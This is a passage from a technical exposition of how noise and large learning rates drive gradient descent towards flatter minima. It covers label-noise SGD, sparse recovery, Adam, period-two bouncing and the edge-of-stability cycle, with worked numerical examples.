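Much of the apparent dependence on η arises because people compare runs of limited length. As long as the slope of the trace stays similar, the distance drifted is proportional to η² for a fixed number of steps and to η for a fixed training time. A run at a small learning rate can therefore appear to have settled when it has not had time to move. However, the theorem gives no error bound for a particular learning rate, so we can't use it to establish that a rate such as 0.1 is small enough for its equation to hold.

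### Recovering a sparse target

The limit theorem makes it possible to prove that the drift can improve predictions. Li and colleagues considered a linear target, where each output is the inner product of an input with w*, an unknown list of d numbers of which only κ are nonzero. The model estimates each number as uⱼ² − vⱼ², so it has 2d weights. When the number of examples n is smaller than d, many different estimates fit the data exactly.

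For inputs made of random +1s and −1s, the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is four times the sum of all the uⱼ² and vⱼ². Coordinate j of the estimate is uⱼ² − vⱼ². For a given value of that coordinate, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, and it then equals the coordinate's absolute value. Minimising the trace over all exact fits therefore means choosing the estimate whose coordinates have the smallest sum of absolute values. Statisticians have long used this criterion to find sparse solutions, and it recovers w* from on the order of κ ln d examples.

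The hard part of the proof is showing that the drift reaches this minimum. Every stationary point lies on the edge of the manifold, where some weights are zero and the equation for the drift breaks down. Li and colleagues proved that the drift still converges and that it cannot stop at a worse stationary point. Label-noise SGD with a small enough learning rate therefore recovers the target to any chosen accuracy, with high probability, from almost any starting weights.

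Li, Wang and Arora compared this with gradient descent in the kernel regime, where the initial weights are so large that small relative changes are enough to fit the data. The gradients of the outputs barely change during training, so the model behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Gradient descent can then only learn a combination of the n training inputs. If these are random, the projection of w* onto their span has on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*. The expected error is therefore at least (1 − n/d)‖w*‖² for any learning-rate schedule and any number of steps, so gradient descent in this regime needs on the order of d examples to reach a small error.

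With d = 10,000 and κ = 50, for example, κ ln d is about 460. With 460 examples, gradient descent in the kernel regime would still have at least 95% of the error of a model that always predicts zero. (The theorem for label noise leaves its constant unspecified, so 460 is a scale rather than a guarantee.)

This result separates label-noise SGD from gradient descent with large initial weights. Gradient descent from small weights can also find sparse solutions in this model without noise, so the result shows that label noise can remove the dependence on the starting point. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds a similar escape from the kernel regime in another model, where label noise makes the second layer oscillate.

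### When sampling noise disappears

Most people do not add random errors to their training targets. Ordinary SGD gets its noise only from sampling training examples, and that noise vanishes once the network fits every example exactly, so the weights stop moving. As Damian and colleagues note, SGD started at either of their two poor ResNet18 solutions would stay there.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows the same contrast during training. These networks learn the components of their target one after another. The random motion along a component disappears once the network has learned it, unless there is label noise.

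Many real datasets already contain label noise. Blanc and colleagues observe that adding ±δ to each target is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. No network can fit both copies, so the noise never vanishes. A language model cannot fit fresh text exactly either, so the account applies more naturally to it than to an image classifier that has memorised its training set.

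The drift towards a lower trace depends on the noise covariance being proportional to the Hessian, which is not guaranteed. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, state that a similar argument can establish this proportionality for small batches and for cross-entropy, but it still depends on the data and the model. It can fail if examples differ greatly in how noisy their targets are.

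### Noise of other shapes

For general noise, the drift lowers a weighted sum of curvatures, with weights that depend on the noise. Li, Wen and Lyu describe the drift as a "semi-gradient", meaning that at each moment the parameters move as if the noise were fixed, although it may change as they move. As a result, no single quantity is guaranteed to keep falling. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which ordinary SGD cycles forever.

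Even label noise can favour sharper minima if its variance differs between outputs. *Learning the identity* (2026) reports experiments on a two-layer linear network with two outputs, trained to reproduce its input. The label noise has variance s on one output and 2 − s on the other. With equal noise, the drift favours balanced layers. With unequal noise, theory predicts that in the less noisy direction the first layer multiplies its input by s^¼ and the second multiplies the result by s^−¼. The trained networks settled near these values, and more closely at η = 0.0005 than at 0.001. For s = 0.0001 the predicted factors are 0.1 and 10, and the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is about 25 times as large at that solution as at the balanced one.

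In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) construct more extreme cases. One has a single weight w and the loss xw²/2, where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability at each step. The average loss is −w²/4, so w = 0 is a maximum, and full-batch gradient descent moves away from it. But at η = 1, a step with x = 1 sends w to zero, where it stays, while a step with x = −2 triples it. After t steps, the chance that w is still nonzero is only 2⁻ᵗ. The average of w over many runs still grows, because w becomes enormous in a few of them.

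The same happens whenever the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative, which in this example means learning rates between 0.5 and about 1.28. Below 0.5, the weight escapes the maximum. The example is therefore consistent with a theorem about learning rates tending to zero, but it shows that extending the theorem to large steps requires further argument.

Li, Wang and Arora also construct an example with two flat minima and two sharp ones. The noise disappears at the sharp minima but persists at the flat ones, so SGD can settle only at a sharp one. Because these minima are isolated points, the example doesn't address drift along a connected set, but it does refute the claim that SGD noise always favours flatness.

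Their small neural network is a more direct challenge to the noise account. It outputs w₂w₁² for its only input, and the target is −1 or 2 with equal probability, which is label noise with δ = 1.5 around a target of 0.5. At η = 0.001, the weights ended in the valley of minima, as the noise account requires. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the origin, a saddle point where the loss is 2.5, compared with 2.25 in the valley. Training diverged just above η = 0.108, so the failure occurs close to the largest usable learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are "simplistic toy examples", and it is unknown whether anything similar happens in large networks.

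### Momentum, Adam and larger learning rates

Momentum changes the speed of the drift more than its direction. Damian and colleagues find that momentum β multiplies the strength of the regularisation by 1/(1 − β), which is ten at the usual setting of 0.9. Momentum also multiplies the total effect of each gradient by the same factor, so it acts much like a larger learning rate. Consistent with this, Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) find in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* that SGD behaves similarly with and without momentum, over both short and long periods, when the learning rate is small and noise is the main source of instability.

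Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, does change where the drift stops. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Under label noise, this average is proportional to the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian, so Adam takes smaller steps for weights with high curvature. Li, Wen and Lyu prove that the drift can stop only where the sum of the square roots of these diagonal entries has no slope along the manifold. For SGD, the same condition applies to the sum of the entries themselves.

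In the sparse problem above, the square roots favour sparsity even more strongly. With d = 10,000 and κ = 50, Adam's test loss dropped sharply at about 420 training examples, whereas SGD's declined more gradually as the dataset grew. But when the task was to recover a low-rank matrix, Adam ended with a larger trace of the Hessian and a higher test error than SGD. The proof assumes that Adam's running average covers on the order of 1/η² steps, and it leaves out weight decay, which practitioners often use.

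Extending the account to larger learning rates starts from the exact jitter variance, ηc/(2 − ηh). As ηh approaches 2, curvature barely damps the jitter, and the drift away from steep regions becomes much stronger. Damian and colleagues include this effect in their regulariser. For each curvature h it equals

−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2) = h/4 + ηh²/16 + …

The formula's first term gives the trace. The later terms penalise large curvatures more heavily, and the largest curvature dominates near the stability threshold. The proof covers any learning rate that stays a fixed margin below the threshold, so noise and step size already jointly affect the drift at moderate rates. The formula becomes infinite at the threshold and no longer applies there.

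Hofmann works out what happens there in the two-weight model. Near the balanced minimum, where the sharpness is 2 and the threshold corresponds to η = 1, label noise of standard deviation σ shrinks D by a fraction of about η²σ²/(1 − η) per step. Close to η = 1 a different formula takes over and the rate stays finite. Above η = 1 the weights bounce between two points even without noise, and the bouncing shrinks D by itself. For σ = 0.05 the predicted rates are:

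| Learning rate η | Source of the error that shrinks D | Fall in D per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Label noise | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | Label noise | 0.13% |
| 1.0 | Noise amplified at the threshold | 3.3% |
| 1.1 | Bouncing, with no noise needed | 11% |

In simulations near the threshold, the measured rate was 13% above the prediction at this noise level and within 1% of it at σ = 0.01. The formula at the threshold relies on an approximation that Hofmann does not prove for the original update rule. But the identity for D holds throughout, and the error appears in it only as a square. Noise and bouncing can both keep the error from shrinking to zero, and in this model both move the weights towards the same balanced minimum.

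## The bouncing account: Ma, Kunin, Wu and Ying (2022)

On a parabola, gradient descent diverges once the curvature exceeds 2/η. Yet neural networks often train successfully with a sharpness above that threshold, even without gradient noise. In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) trained three networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent at η = 2/30. Each had two hidden layers of 200 neurons. The tanh and ReLU networks trained successfully. The third network had no activation function, so it could only compute a linear function of its input, and it diverged.

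Ma and colleagues propose that training at large learning rates doesn't diverge because the loss rises more slowly than a parabola away from its minimum. When the weights overshoot, the slope they reach is gentler than a parabola's, so the bounces settle at a fixed size instead of growing. Even without randomness, the weights drift along the valley towards flatter minima as they bounce across it.

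### Measuring the shape of the valley

To measure this shape, Ma and colleagues trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and DenseNet121 on 5,000 images from 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They ran gradient descent until the loss had stopped or almost stopped falling, and assumed that the weights were then oscillating around a minimum. From a point on each path, they moved the weights back and forth along the gradient and recorded the loss.

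In all three networks, the loss along this line was convex near the minimum and grew subquadratically (more slowly than a parabola). The second differences of the loss, which are proportional to curvature, fell with distance from the minimum.

Each measurement covers a single line at a late point in training. *Self-Stabilization* reports experiments in which the loss was usually subquadratic when training first became unstable, but gradually became superquadratic (rising faster than a parabola) as training continued. So we can't assume that the shape Ma and colleagues found holds throughout a run.

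### Why the bounce settles

The main theorem concerns a loss f(x) with one weight. Its minimum is at x = 0, it is symmetric, and its curvature falls steadily towards zero with distance. Suppose that one step carries the weight from x to −x, so that the next step carries it back. Then x − ηf′(x) = −x, or

ηf′(x) = 2x

Dividing by ηx gives f′(x)/x = 2/η. The left-hand side is the average curvature between 0 and x, which equals f″(0) at the minimum and falls towards zero with distance. If f″(0) is above 2/η, the average equals 2/η at exactly one distance X, and the weight can jump between X and −X forever in a period-two orbit. No such orbit exists if f″(0) is below 2/η.

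The orbit also attracts nearby points. From a positive position x, one step gives

x(next) + X = (1 − ηc)(x − X)

where c is the average curvature between x and X. Because curvature falls with distance, c is smaller than the average between 0 and X, which is 2/η. The factor 1 − ηc therefore lies between −1 and 1, and each step brings the weight closer to the orbit. Ma and colleagues conclude that above the threshold, gradient descent converges to the orbit from almost every starting point. The exceptions are points from which some step lands exactly on the minimum.

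One of their test functions is

f(x) = (1 + |x|) ln(1 + |x|) − |x|

Its slope has size ln(1 + |x|) and its curvature is 1/(1 + |x|), so the curvature at the minimum is 1 and the weight converges to 0 for learning rates up to 2. For larger rates, solving η ln(1 + x) = 2x gives the orbits:

| Learning rate η | Stability threshold 2/η | Where the weight ends up | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
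| 2.5 | 0.8 | ±0.54 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.67 | ±1.14 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.4 | ±4.05 | 0.20 |

Suppose the weight starts at 0.1 and η = 3. On a parabola with the same curvature at its minimum, the weight's distance from the minimum doubles at every step and reaches 102 after ten steps. On f, the distance is 0.19, 0.33, 0.52, 0.74 and 0.92 after each of the first five steps, and 1.14 after ten. If η falls during the run, the weight moves to the smaller orbit for the new rate, or to the minimum if the new rate is low enough.

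In this model, the curvature at both ends of the orbit is always below 2/η because it is lower there than the average along the jump. But *Self-Stabilization* notes that the sharpness usually hovers above 2/η in networks trained with cross-entropy, so the one-dimensional model doesn't fully describe the bouncing in real networks.

The condition on the average carries over better. Ahn and colleagues measured the average curvature along individual training steps in tanh and ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, and it settled near 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that, for any number of weights, gradient descent returns to the same point after two steps if and only if the first step is an eigenvector of the Hessian averaged along that step, with eigenvalue 2/η.

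### How bouncing produces drift

With a single isolated minimum, the weight can only bounce in place. To get a valley, Ma and colleagues use the loss f(h(x)y), where x is the position along the valley, y is the position across it, and h is a positive function. The minima form the line y = 0, and the curvature across it is h(x)²f″(0), so a smaller h means a flatter minimum. One step of gradient descent gives

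y(next) = y − ηh f′(hy)

x(next) = x − ηy f′(hy) h′

When y jumps to −y, the first equation requires ηf′(hy) = 2y/h. Substituting this into the second gives

x(next) = x − 2y² h′/h

The weights therefore move along the valley by −2y² times the gradient of log h, towards flatter minima. As in the noise account, the position across the valley, y, is squared, so the contributions from the two sides do not cancel. The learning rate affects the drift by changing the size of the bounce.

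Their example uses the test function f above with h = 1/(1 + 0.01x), η = 3 and a start at x = 1, y = 1. If we multiply the equation for y by h, we see that hy follows the one-dimensional rule with an effective learning rate of ηh². The bouncing therefore lasts while ηh² is above 2. It stops where 1 + 0.01x reaches √1.5, near x = 22.5. The formula gives the following values along the way:

| Position x | Sharpness on the valley floor | ηh² | Size of bounce | Drift per step |
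|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2.94 | 1.08 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 0.57 | 0.0058 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.10 | 0.00017 |
| 22.5 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The drift slows sharply as the bounce shrinks. By this formula, the weights need about 800 steps to reach x = 10 and about 11,000 more to reach x = 20. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, gradient descent followed the formula closely, slowing down and finally stopping. Drift driven by label noise would instead continue towards the flattest minimum.

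Ahn and colleagues prove that from almost every starting point, gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, whether or not the minimum is isolated. They also give an example in which gradient descent reaches a flatter minimum instead. A network with two weights, a and b, outputs a·tanh(b) for an input of 1, and the target is 0. The minima at b = 0 have sharpness 2a². The minimum nearest the starting point, a = 13 and b = 0.01, has a sharpness of 338, but at η = 2/150 the threshold is 150. Gradient descent bounced along the valley and settled at a ≈ 8.7, where the sharpness is about 150.

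The same run diverged without the tanh. But its learning rate was about 4.5 divided by the starting sharpness, and gradient descent on a product of two weights can converge at rates up to about 4 divided by the sharpness. The linear version would probably have converged at a slightly lower rate, so the example makes the tanh look more important than it is.

### Does the bounce settle fast enough?

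The drift formula assumes that the bounce always has its settled size for the current position. This is reasonable if the bounce adjusts much faster than the weights move along the valley. In the example above, h changes by only about 1% for each unit of x, so the assumption holds well.

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves a similar separation for losses of the form l(xy), where x and y are two weights and l satisfies a condition on its derivatives. For small η, and starting weights just above the stability threshold, training has three phases:

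1. The product xy quickly approaches a period-two orbit, while x² + y² barely changes.
2. The weights drift slowly along a series of such orbits as x² + y² falls, which makes the nearby minima flatter.
3. Once the sharpness is slightly below 2/η, the bouncing dies away and the weights converge.

In the second phase, x² + y² changes by a fraction of order η² every two steps, which is slow enough for the bounce to adjust to the change. The proof requires the starting point to be close to a minimum and the two weights to be very unequal.

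The bounce does not always settle in this way. In the model studied in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), its size first follows a repeating cycle, and over a longer period the cycles shrink or grow, depending on a parameter. In neural networks, the oscillation seems to lose energy consistently when only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, which supports the assumption in that case.

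### Small wells inside large ones

Ma and colleagues also plotted the loss of a VGG11 network over longer distances, both along the gradient and in a random direction. The minimum lay in a small, sharp well inside a much wider, flatter one. They call this structure "separate scales" and use it to explain the effects of learning rate decay (lowering η during training).

Ma, Kunin, Wu and Ying trained a network twice from the same starting weights with a learning rate of η = 0.1. They lowered the rate to 0.01 at epoch 250 in one run and at epoch 500 in the other, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Test accuracy was already improving only very slowly by epoch 250, but lowering the rate later gave better final accuracy. If the loss were quadratic, the timing would affect only the speed of convergence. In VGG11, lowering the rate at epoch 250, 300 or 350 sent the weights in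 very different directions.

Their explanation uses a loss with two weights and two valleys that cross at the origin. The large valley is wide, runs along the first axis, and becomes flatter towards the crossing. The small valley is narrow and runs along the second axis. With a large learning rate, the weights cannot settle in the small valley, but they bounce across the large one and drift along it towards the crossing. If the learning rate drops when they are near the crossing, the weights can enter the small valley and lower the loss further.

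Ma et al. started gradient descent 20 units from the crossing with a learning rate of η = 2.5, which gives a sharpness threshold of 0.8. The sharpness of the large valley falls from 1.96 at the start to 1 at the crossing, so it stays above the threshold and the weights bounce all the way. They then lowered η to 0.25, which raises the threshold to 8 and ends the bouncing across the large valley. After that, only the faint outer slope of the small valley pulls the weights towards the crossing. Runs in which they lowered η at step 650, 700 or 750 had similar losses at that step but took very different times to converge. Lowering η too early can even leave the weights at a worse minimum in the large valley.

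This explains how useful movement can continue while the loss looks almost constant. It does not explain the gain in test accuracy, because the toy loss has no test data. Gradient noise could also make a late drop in the learning rate helpful in ordinary SGD, since noise-driven drift slows when the learning rate falls.

### A possible origin in the training data

Why would a network's loss have walls that become gentler with distance? Ma and colleagues suggest that training examples of very different sizes are one cause. They demonstrate this with three ReLU neurons that share a single weight w. For a positive input x, the network outputs

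1 − σ(wx + 1) + 2σ(wx) − σ(wx − 1)

where σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This equals |wx| as long as |wx| is below 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. If the target is 0, the squared error for one example is therefore a parabola with curvature 2x² out to |w| = 1/x, and flat afterwards. Large inputs give narrow, steep bowls and small inputs give wide, shallow ones.

The training loss averages these bowls. With three inputs of 1, 10 and 100, its curvature is:

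| Distance of w from zero | Curvature of the loss |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 6,734 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 67 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Above 1 | 0 |

This is a small, sharp well inside larger, flatter ones. When there are many inputs, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and C, the wells merge. The loss is then C²w²/3 up to |w| = 1/C and 1 − 2/(3C|w|) beyond that, so it grows subquadratically. The same mechanism can produce both shapes that Ma and colleagues observed.

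Uneven data produces this effect only if the network also responds nonlinearly to its weights, here by levelling off. If every example's loss were a full parabola, their average would also be a parabola. Ahn and colleagues produce a similar effect without data. On the quadratic loss 20a² + b², gradient descent diverges at η = 2/39, just above the limit of 2/40. When they apply tanh to the same loss, its shape barely changes near the minimum but flattens further out, and gradient descent stays within a bounded region.

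Ma and colleagues point out that the usual standardisation of images before training applies one fixed transformation to the whole dataset, so individual images can still differ greatly in magnitude. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying an input by k has the same effect as multiplying all the weights by k^(1/L). Two inputs that differ only by a factor of k and have the same target therefore give losses with the same shape at different weight scales. This makes the explanation plausible for deep networks, but it does not establish that differences in image magnitude caused the shapes measured in VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121.

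### Which losses allow stable bouncing

Subquadratic growth on both sides of a minimum is not necessary for stable bouncing. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, studied one-dimensional losses at learning rates just above the threshold. They found that a period-two orbit exists if, at the minimum,

3(f‴)² > f″f⁗

A negative fourth derivative f⁗ makes the curvature fall on both sides of the minimum, as Ma and colleagues assume. A nonzero third derivative f‴ makes it fall on one side and rise on the other, and the fall on one side can be enough to keep the oscillation bounded. Chen and Bruna show that squared error satisfies conditions of this kind when the model's output is a function of the weight such as tanh, sigmoid or softplus.

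The two-weight loss (xy − 1)²/2 from earlier sections is an example. When the weights are equal, each follows gradient descent on (x² − 1)²/4, which grows faster than a parabola at large x. At the minimum x = 1, the left-hand side of the condition is 108 and the right-hand side is 12. Above η = 1, the weights bounce even without noise. At η = 1.1, they alternate together between 0.81 and 1.12, while the output xy alternates between 0.66 and 1.25.

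The sharpness at the minimum does not determine whether bouncing is stable. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) compares x²/2 + x⁴/4 with x²/2 − x⁴/4, which both have curvature 1 at zero. Once η exceeds 2, gradient descent diverges on the first function but settles into a period-two orbit on the second. As η increases further, gradient descent on the second function follows longer cycles, then becomes chaotic, and diverges above η = 4.

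With several weights, even the shape of the loss along the steepest direction can mislead. One of their examples is

L = x₁²/2 + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10

Gradient descent bounces stably above the threshold if β is greater than 0.2 or less than −0.2, even though the loss grows faster than a parabola along the steepest direction, x₁, which suggests divergence. The term βx₁²x₂ pushes x₂ in the same direction on both sides of the bounce, and this movement reduces the curvature across x₁. For these values of β, the reduction outweighs the effect of the quartic term.

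Mulayoff and Stich derive an exact condition that adds up such contributions from every direction. Chen and Bruna had proposed that their condition, applied along the steepest direction, was necessary for stable bouncing, but it is sufficient and not necessary. The result also limits what we can infer from the measurements by Ma and colleagues, because superquadratic growth along a line does not rule out stable bouncing.

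The exact condition requires positive curvature in every direction, so it doesn't apply when the minima form a manifold. Gan's theorem for l(xy) allows a curve of minima, and it covers two-class cross-entropy when the labels are soft enough for a finite minimum to exist. It requires 3(l‴)² to exceed l″l⁗, which is the earlier condition applied to l. For squared error both sides are zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two-weight example. Gan also trained a tanh network on two classes of CIFAR-10 and calculated a many-dimensional version of this quantity. It was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η, as the theory suggests.

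### Several steep directions and distant walls

Ma and colleagues extend their theorem to losses that are sums of separate one-dimensional functions along perpendicular directions. Gradient descent then bounces or converges along each direction independently of the others. Chen and Bruna object that the directions are not independent in matrix factorisation. They factorised matrices whose two largest eigenvalues were σ₁² and σ₂², at learning rates with ησ₁² slightly above 1, so that the steepest direction was unstable. Training stayed bounded only if η(σ₁² + σ₂²) was below about 2, so the second direction affects whether training can bounce along the first without diverging.

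The motion also became more complicated as the learning rate rose. It had period two up to ησ₁² = 1.23 and period four up to 1.28, and was mostly chaotic above that. Ma and colleagues see chaos in some of their own nonconvex examples. For a broad class of subquadratic losses with a single minimum, they prove only that the weights eventually stay within a bounded region, whose size depends on the learning rate. This rules out divergence, but the weights may not bounce regularly, so the drift formula may not apply.

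The shape of the loss far from the minimum also matters. Wang and colleagues compare losses that share the minima xy = 1 and classify each by its "degree of regularity", roughly the power of xy with which it grows at large distances. For their losses of degree at most 1, a wide range of starting points leads to a final sharpness just below 2/η. For losses of degree 6 or more, the stricter cap of 1/η described earlier applies to many starting points, and the weights then approach the minima from one side, without bouncing at the end.

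They tested this idea on small networks by combining two loss functions with three activation functions. The Huber loss grows linearly for large errors, while squared error grows quadratically. The degrees, calculated for a simplified network, were:

| Loss | tanh | ReLU | Cubed ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Squared error | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The sharpness settled near 2/η only in the three cases with degree 0 or 1. In the other three, it settled there once the networks had batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input using its mean and variance over the data. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to this rescaling, which keeps the activation function's inputs within a limited range.

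But the loss's growth at large distances doesn't determine whether the weights bounce stably either. Ma et al. took a loss of degree 1 and added three narrow bumps at moderate distances from the minimum, leaving the loss almost unchanged both near the minimum and far away. In their simulation, the final sharpness no longer approached 2/η. Conversely, starting very close to the minima can bring the sharpness near 2/η even for a loss of degree 6. Stable bouncing therefore depends on the whole region the weights cross, and that region changes as a network trains.

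## Large steps over a whole training run: the edge of stability

The bouncing described so far starts close to a minimum. Most of a training run happens earlier, while the loss is still falling, and full-batch gradient descent usually bounces then too. In 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that a network's sharpness tends to rise to 2/η and then stay near that value for much of the remaining run, while the weights oscillate and the loss falls unevenly.

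### What happens at the threshold

Their main example was the small network from the section on small steps, with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. With squared error and η = 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly, but it never reached the threshold of 600. This rise during stable training is called progressive sharpening.

At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. When the sharpness rose to 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a parabola. At first the oscillation was too small to affect the loss noticeably, but the loss jumped about 215 steps after the crossing. The loss soon began to fall again, with further short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this phase the edge of stability.

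The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained separately with squared error and with cross-entropy. It also appeared in a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, in deep linear networks, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. The next few eigenvalues of the Hessian also rose to about 2/η, so a network can end up oscillating in several directions at once. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the threshold for that method instead of 2/η.

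Cohen and colleagues tested whether the networks had stopped sharpening on their own. They trained at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps, by which time the sharpness had levelled off at 200, and then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. The larger steps had therefore been preventing further sharpening.

Avoiding the oscillation slows training, as we saw with the VGG network in the section on small steps. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, a traditional recommendation that keeps the loss falling. This did much worse than a fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss rise.

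In wide or shallow networks, and on easy datasets, progressive sharpening may raise the sharpness only a little, so fairly large learning rates can remain stable throughout training. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the loss flattens as p approaches 1, even though the output becomes more sensitive to the weights.

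The cause of progressive sharpening is still unclear (Regis and Chewi, 2026, *Rod Flow*), and the theories below assume that it happens without explaining why.

### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee explain why the oscillation does not grow forever. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation and u the unit vector along the steepest direction there. At a distance x from the centre along u, the loss is approximately

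L(w̄ + xu) ≈ L(w̄) + x u·∇L(w̄) + (x²/2) S(w̄)

where S is the sharpness. To find the gradient at the displaced point, we differentiate each term with respect to w̄:

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + (x²/2)∇S(w̄)

The usual analysis of gradient descent stops at the term xSu, which pulls the weights back across the valley and causes the oscillation. The extra term, (x²/2)∇S, points towards higher sharpness, but gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this term moves the weights towards lower sharpness.

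When x changes sign from one step to the next, the contributions of xSu nearly cancel, but those of the squared term add up. On average, oscillation therefore adds a drift of

−(ηx²/2)∇S

per step. We have already seen this drift in two other forms. Label noise gives x² an average of about ηc/2, where c measures the strength of the noise, and the drift becomes −(η²c/4)∇S. This is the formula of Li, Wang and Arora for a single steep direction. In the valley studied by Ma and colleagues, the sharpness is proportional to h², and near the threshold the same expression becomes −2x² times the gradient of log h. The noise and bouncing accounts therefore agree on how sideways motion produces drift. They disagree about what keeps the weights moving sideways and how far they move.

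### The four-stage cycle

Away from a minimum, ordinary descent also changes the sharpness. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how strongly the downhill direction raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Write y for the sharpness minus 2/η. If α and β are roughly constant, and ∇L and ∇S both lie in flat directions, the motion reduces to two equations:

x(next) = −(1 + ηy)x

y(next) = y + η(α − βx²/2)

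The first is the parabola rule from earlier, with a curvature of 2/η + y. In the second, α raises the sharpness and the oscillation lowers it. Together they produce a cycle with four stages:

1. **Progressive sharpening.** The oscillation is tiny, so the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. **Blow-up.** Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows exponentially.
3. **Self-stabilisation.** When x² exceeds 2α/β, the oscillation lowers the sharpness faster than ordinary descent raises it.
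4. **Return to stability.** Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and progressive sharpening takes over again.

For example, take η = 0.01, α = 25 and β = 500,000, so that the sharpness rises by 0.25 per step when there is no oscillation. If the oscillation has size 0.0001 when the sharpness crosses 200, a smooth approximation to the equations gives:

| Point in the cycle | Sharpness | Size of oscillation | Extra loss |
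|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness crosses the threshold | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Sharpness is highest | 214 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Oscillation is largest | 200 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| Sharpness is lowest | 186 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness crosses the threshold again | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The cycle takes roughly 150 steps. The loss spikes in the middle because that is when the weights are highest on the valley walls, although the valley floor beneath them keeps descending.

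Damian, Nichani and Lee point out that the smooth equations become those of a predator-prey model after a change of variables, with two populations that rise and fall in turn. The solutions of these equations repeat the same cycle forever, but in experiments with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Transformer, the cycles died down after a few rounds. The sharpness settled at the threshold and the oscillation settled at a size of √(2α/β), the only nonzero size at which the two effects on sharpness balance.

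They also prove that a more detailed version of the equations predicts the loss, the sharpness and the weights with small errors. The proof covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, which is comparable to one cycle rather than a whole run. It assumes that all the other eigenvalues stay clearly below the threshold and that the fourth derivatives of the loss are small. The fourth-derivative condition failed in some of their experiments, especially with logistic loss, and they needed a more general set of equations for those cases. When several eigenvalues reached the threshold, the motion looked much more chaotic.

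### Holding the sharpness down and lowering it

Large steps have a different effect during most of training than near a minimum, as the equation for y shows. While the loss is still falling, α is usually positive, so the oscillation mostly cancels a rise in sharpness that would otherwise occur. The sharpness stays near 2/η and does not have to fall below its earlier values.

Gradient flow raised the VGG network's sharpness from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, whereas the threshold 2/η is 12.5 at η = 0.16. If the sharpness settled near that threshold under gradient descent, it roughly doubled during training but ended about 180 times lower than the gradient flow peak. A final sharpness near 2/η therefore does not show that a network moved to a flatter region than where it started.

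On the manifold of minima, the gradient is zero, so α is zero too. Nothing pushes the sharpness up, and any oscillation lowers it. With α = 0, the smooth version of the equations keeps

y² + βx²/2

constant. Suppose the weights start with almost no oscillation, next to a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above the threshold. When the oscillation has died away, y² must have returned to its starting value, but y is now negative. The sharpness therefore ends about as far below 2/η as it started above it.

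The two-weight example from the section on small steps behaves this way. At η = 0.6, the sharpness was 3.51 at the nearest minimum, 0.18 above the threshold, and 3.15 at the end, 0.18 below it. In the valley that Ma and colleagues studied, the drift instead stops at the threshold. The loss there grows subquadratically, which limits the bounce before it can carry the weights further.

Large steps can also lower the sharpness far from a minimum if the sharpness starts above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) in which networks whose initial sharpness was too high sometimes jumped to a flatter region instead of diverging. Raising the learning rate during training has a similar effect because it lowers the 2/η threshold. Damian, Nichani and Lee suggest that this is why learning rate warm-up, a gradual increase in η at the start of training, lets networks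 train at rates that would otherwise make them diverge. Each small increase lowers the sharpness a little, which makes the next increase safe.

### The central flow

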